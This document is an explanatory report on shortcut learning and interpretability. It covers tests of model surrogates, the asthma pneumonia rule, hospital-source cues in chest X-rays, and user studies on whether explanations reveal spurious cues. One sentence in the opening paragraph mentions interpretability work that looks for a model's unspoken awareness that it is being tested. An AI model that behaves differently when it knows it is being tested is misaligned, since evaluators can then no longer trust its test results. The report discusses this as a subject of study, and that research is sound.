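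Success on controls is also only indirect evidence about other networks. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a test with known answers is good to the extent that the factors it can check overlap with those people want to investigate. Anthropic, for instance, has used interpretability tools to look for a model's unspoken awareness that it is being tested, but there is no known answer to check the results against.

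Retraining without the named cue tests whether the cue causes the network's mistakes. If it does, accuracy on conflict apples should rise when the network no longer receives the lane number. But accuracy may not rise if the other readings reveal the lane, just as postcodes can reveal race. Because retraining produces a different network, an improvement shows that the plant has found a remedy but is weaker evidence about how the old network worked.

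The first table gives the results to expect in each situation, and the second gives the requirements and weaknesses of each check.

| Check | Faithful report of a shortcut | Failed extraction from a good network | Both faults at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity on ordinary inputs | High | Often high | Often high |
| Fidelity on conflict inputs | High | Low | Low |
| Network's task accuracy on conflict inputs | Low | High | Low |
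| Extraction from control models | Returns whichever rule the control follows | Returns the lane rule from a control that judges the fruit | Returns firmness and colour from a control that follows the lane |
| Intervention on the cue that the surrogate names | Changing the lane changes the network's answers | Changing the lane has no effect | Changing firmness and colour has no effect |
| Retraining without the named cue | Accuracy on conflict inputs rises if the other inputs are good enough | Accuracy on conflict inputs stays high | Accuracy on conflict inputs stays low |

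| Check | What it needs | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity on ordinary inputs | Unlabelled inputs and access to the network's answers | All three situations can produce a high score |
| Fidelity on conflict inputs | A suspected cue, and inputs on which it departs from the intended rule | The surrogate may name a third cue that these inputs do not isolate |
| Network's task accuracy on conflict inputs | Correct answers for those inputs | A good network may fail because the inputs are strange, as with Pong's invisible opponent |
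| Extraction from control models | One network known to follow the intended rule and another with a planted shortcut | The controls may be easier to describe than the network under study |
| Intervention on the named cue | A way to change the cue alone, and a way to keep it while scrambling the rest | Edited inputs may be unrealistic, and removing a cue shows only that the network needs it |
| Retraining without the named cue | The training data, and enough computing power to train again | Other inputs may stand in for the cue, and the new network may differ in other ways |

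## Medical and image cases, and whether people notice the wrong rule

Several of these checks need conflict inputs with known answers, which can be impossible to collect in medicine. A hospital cannot send pneumonia patients home at random to see which ones die. Researchers have to rely on doctors' existing knowledge, data from other hospitals, or cues they plant themselves.

### The asthma rule

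*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is chance.) The project also tried a method that learns if-then rules, which was less accurate but produced rules that people could read. One of them was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying.

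The rule was true of the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The rule is still dangerous for deciding whom to admit, because asthmatics are at much higher risk if they stay at home.

The rule learner worked from the patient records, not from the network's outputs, so its rule is not a surrogate of the network and nobody could have read the network's policy from it. Caruana and colleagues infer that if the rule learner had found the pattern, the networks had "certainly" learned it too. This is plausible, because logistic regression also learned it. Two decades later, so did a GA2M, a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features.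 A pattern that three different methods find is probably strong in the data. But a network could have applied it only to some patients, or relied on related entries such as wheezing. A direct test would change "no asthma" to "asthma" in some records and see whether the network's predicted risk fell.

A separately trained model can also miss patterns that the network has learned. The GA2M associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, possibly because these patients also receive earlier and more aggressive care. According to an AAAS conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers believe the 1990s network had learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease. They did not suspect this at the time because the rule learner had found no such rules. The project had rejected the networks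 because it worried about unknown patterns like these, and it chose logistic regression, in which a doctor can change the weight on asthma by hand.

The asthma rule is more like the badly chosen reward in Kangaroo than the opponent's paddle in Pong. The hospital needed to predict which patients would die without treatment, but the records show deaths after treatment. The conference abstract describes the pattern as neither right nor wrong in itself, and someone forecasting deaths under existing care would want to keep it.

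The asthma rule was easy to question because it contradicts medical knowledge, but other rules are harder to notice. For example, the GA2M also assigned a lower risk to patients whose blood urea nitrogen had not been measured, probably because doctors seldom order the test for people who look healthy.

### X-rays from three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained convolutional networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They kept X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana as outside data. In the Mount Sinai set, 34.2% of X-rays were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% in the NIH set and 1.0% in the Indiana set.

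A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. On the first test, a model that ignored the images and ranked patients only by hospital would have scored 0.861, because 91% of the X-rays labelled as pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the others came from the NIH.

Another network, trained only to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue is a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. But most individual parts of an NIH image were enough to identify its source with at least 95% certainty, so covering the token would not have hidden the source.

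This shows that the cue was available, but the pneumonia networks may not have used it. To test whether they did, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each source. They kept the pneumonia rate at 5% in every group but varied how many of the cases came from each source.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on the same two sources | AUC on Indiana |
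|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the source revealed about the diagnosis, the better the networks did on familiar hospitals and the worse they did on Indiana. This is strong evidence, obtained without a surrogate, that the networks used the source.

### What outside data can settle

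The fall in AUC from 0.931 to 0.815 shows that the first figure does not carry over to other hospitals, but not that the network detected disease less accurately in Indiana. All the Indiana X-rays come from one hospital system, so recognising the source cannot help to rank them. The fair comparison is therefore with the network's AUC within a single source, which was 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH, no better than in Indiana. The network had apparently learned some signs of disease as well as the source, so a surrogate that used only the source would leave out part of its policy.

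A fall in performance also doesn't show which cue the model used. The Indiana X-rays all came from outpatients, while most of those from Mount Sinai were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The Mount Sinai labels also counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The Indiana data had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the 0.815 is uncertain too, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885.

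*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes networks that lost half their predictive performance on outside data. The researchers attribute this to cues specific to the source of the training data, since real signs of disease should also be predictive elsewhere. They then trained on a second dataset, expecting fewer misleading cues because its X-rays came from a single region, but performance on outside data was again low.

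Good performance on outside data cannot rule out a shortcut, because the same cue may appear in every hospital's data. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A network that relies on the tube could do well on X-rays from many hospitals and still miss collapsed lungs in untreated emergency patients. The asthma rule would probably also do well on data from other hospitals that send asthmatics to intensive care.

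Editing an image can isolate a cue more precisely, much as switching the lane number does at the apple plant. *RoentMod* (2025) presents a tool that edits real chest X-rays in this way, and its results suggest that leading diagnostic models may still use shortcuts. But someone has to decide what to edit, and people can miss even a conspicuous cue. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department's portable scans had inverted colours, with air appearing white. A network had separated these scans from the inpatient scans without error, but Zech and colleagues noticed the inversion only when they looked through the images by hand.

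### Snow behind the wolves

Explanations are supposed to help people notice such cues. *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) reports the best-known experiment on whether they do. The paper introduced LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to a classifier's answers near one input. For a picture, LIME then shows the parts that contributed most to the answer.

The researchers trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the other two were wrong predictions on conflict inputs, a husky in snow and a wolf without it. The students then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations.

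Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned the snow or background as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The change is large, but every student saw the explanations, so part of it could come from looking at the pictures a second time. The students also didn't judge a good classifier, so the result doesn't show whether explanations would have reduced their trust in that too.

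Another experiment in the same paper had people choose between a worse and a better classifier, both trained to tell texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. The first was right on 94.0% of its ordinary test data but only 57.3% of web pages collected elsewhere. The researchers trained the second after removing many words that do not generalise, and it was right on 88.6% of the test data and 69.0% of the web pages. People recruited online, with no expertise in machine learning, saw explanations of both side by side. They were good at choosing the second, even though the first was more accurate on the ordinary test data.

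### Cues that users do not already suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanations on networks with planted shortcuts and on normal networks. To plant a shortcut, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as having learned the shortcut if adding the tag, pattern or blur to other images switched more than 85% of them to that class, and as normal if it switched less than 10%.

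They tested three kinds of explanation. Heatmaps are importance maps like those made for the Pong agents. TCAV measures how much the model's answer depends on a concept the user supplies, such as "tag". The third kind ranks the training images by their influence on the answer.

Heatmaps usually marked the tag when a network relied on it, but they also marked it when the network did not. Adebayo and colleagues compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marks only the tag, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. For dog breeds, one common method, SmoothGrad, scored 0.76 on the networks with the shortcut and 0.73 on the normal ones. A user could hardly have told from the marked tag which network had learned the shortcut. *Feature salience* (2026) similarly claims that explanations follow how conspicuous a feature is rather than how informative it is for the task. None of the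 heatmap methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to judge dog-breed classifiers. They warned only some participants about possible misleading cues. Everyone rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Shortcut network, warning |
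|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the shortcut network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for someone who doesn't already suspect the cue. The table supports a slightly milder conclusion, because even without a warning, heatmaps and TCAV lowered the median rating for the shortcut network from 4 to 3, while the normal network's stayed at 4. The explanations made people hesitate about the shortcut network, but a rating of 3 would not stop anyone from deploying it.

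The husky experiment can be reconciled with these results because snow is large, familiar and visible in the pictures the students saw. Nobody told them about the snow, and at least 13 mentioned it only after seeing the explanations, so people can discover a cue from explanations. Adebayo and colleagues advise that a heatmap can confirm a visible cue only on images that contain it, so an engineer who inspects only X-rays without the tag will see nothing wrong.

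*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unsuspected cues. Its evaluation compares explanations from networks with and without the shortcut, but someone inspecting a network in a hospital rarely has a shortcut-free one to compare it with. *Mask of Truth* notes that techniques for detecting bias in medical images often require knowing the bias beforehand.

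All these experiments used explanations of single predictions or particular features, not surrogates of a whole model. A heatmap shows which parts of an image a network is sensitive to, but not what rule it applies. A tree or rule list shows the cues it uses, which should make a suspicious cue easier to notice, provided the extraction hasn't left it out.

### Recent experiments on noticing

*When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) found that most people did not object to an AI using an irrelevant cue. The 59 participants rated a simulated AI that classified pictures of people near railway tracks as dangerous or not. Each explanation consisted of five other pictures that the AI supposedly treated as similar. If all five had the same background as the classified picture, the AI was using the background. An instruction video had told participants that too much similarity casts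 doubt on whether the AI will recognise new situations.

On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI 60.1 when the pictures kept the person's distance from the tracks the same and 48.5 when it varied. For the background, the ratings were 55.0 and 53.6, too close to distinguish. Forty participants were indifferent to the background, 14 preferred it to stay the same, and only 5 preferred it to vary, even though a varied background is the better sign that the AI is ignoring it, as it should. Some may have noticed that the background repeated without considering it a fault, since they rated how well the AI had done its job and did not have to name the features it used.

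Müller and Klausing cite earlier studies in which similar explanations did help people detect biases. In those studies, the cue could appear on its own, like a watermark on an X-ray. Participants in the railway study had to notice that a background recurred across several complete scenes and then decide that this was a problem.

People can also miss a cue because the explanation omits it. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, showed 83 people a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts failure for every Black man and success for everyone else. Its accuracy of 93.7% sounds high, but predicting that everyone passes would be 94.8% accurate. One group saw little more than the candidates' profiles and the predictions. Another also saw accuracy statistics, charts of all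 the candidates' features and profiles of similar candidates. This information was correct, but the researchers deliberately left out which features the model used.

The group with the most information followed the model in 82.6% of cases, compared with 69.5% in the other groups, and trusted it more than the group with the least information did. Nobody fully identified the rule, and only three people came close. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem with race or gender, more than in either other group.

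*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports the opposite effect in simulated parole decisions, where explanations made people's decisions fairer. The two results are compatible, because these explanations were about fairness, while those of Correll and colleagues gave people no way to judge it. Both results also fit the earlier experiment in which law students distrusted a bail model once they could see that it used race. But the parole researchers simulated both the AI's recommendations and the explanations, so their result doesn't show that an explanation extracted from a real model would reveal its bias.

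Other recent work suggests that a bad explanation can be worse than none. In a version of the husky task in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), participants had to predict the classifier's answers, which tests understanding more directly than measuring trust does. Those who saw uninformative heatmaps predicted the answers less well. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that image tasks like this one are a weak test, because people can use their own intuition to compensate for a poor explanation.

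Experiments can also overestimate how carefully people look. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that participants did not read every explanation in detail, contrary to its initial assumption. The instructions in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describe shortcut learning, with wolves and snow as the example, before asking participants to mark irrelevant concepts. This tests whether people can judge a cue once they are looking for one, which is easier than noticing it unprompted.

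None of these recent experiments tested whether doctors notice shortcuts in medical models. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns that clinicians may trust a heatmap too readily when it matches their intuition, but presents this as a risk, not an experimental result. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes a procedure that depends less on a doctor's alertness. Software first picks out images and concepts that the model treats unusually, then developers and medical experts decide whether each one is a legitimate sign of disease.
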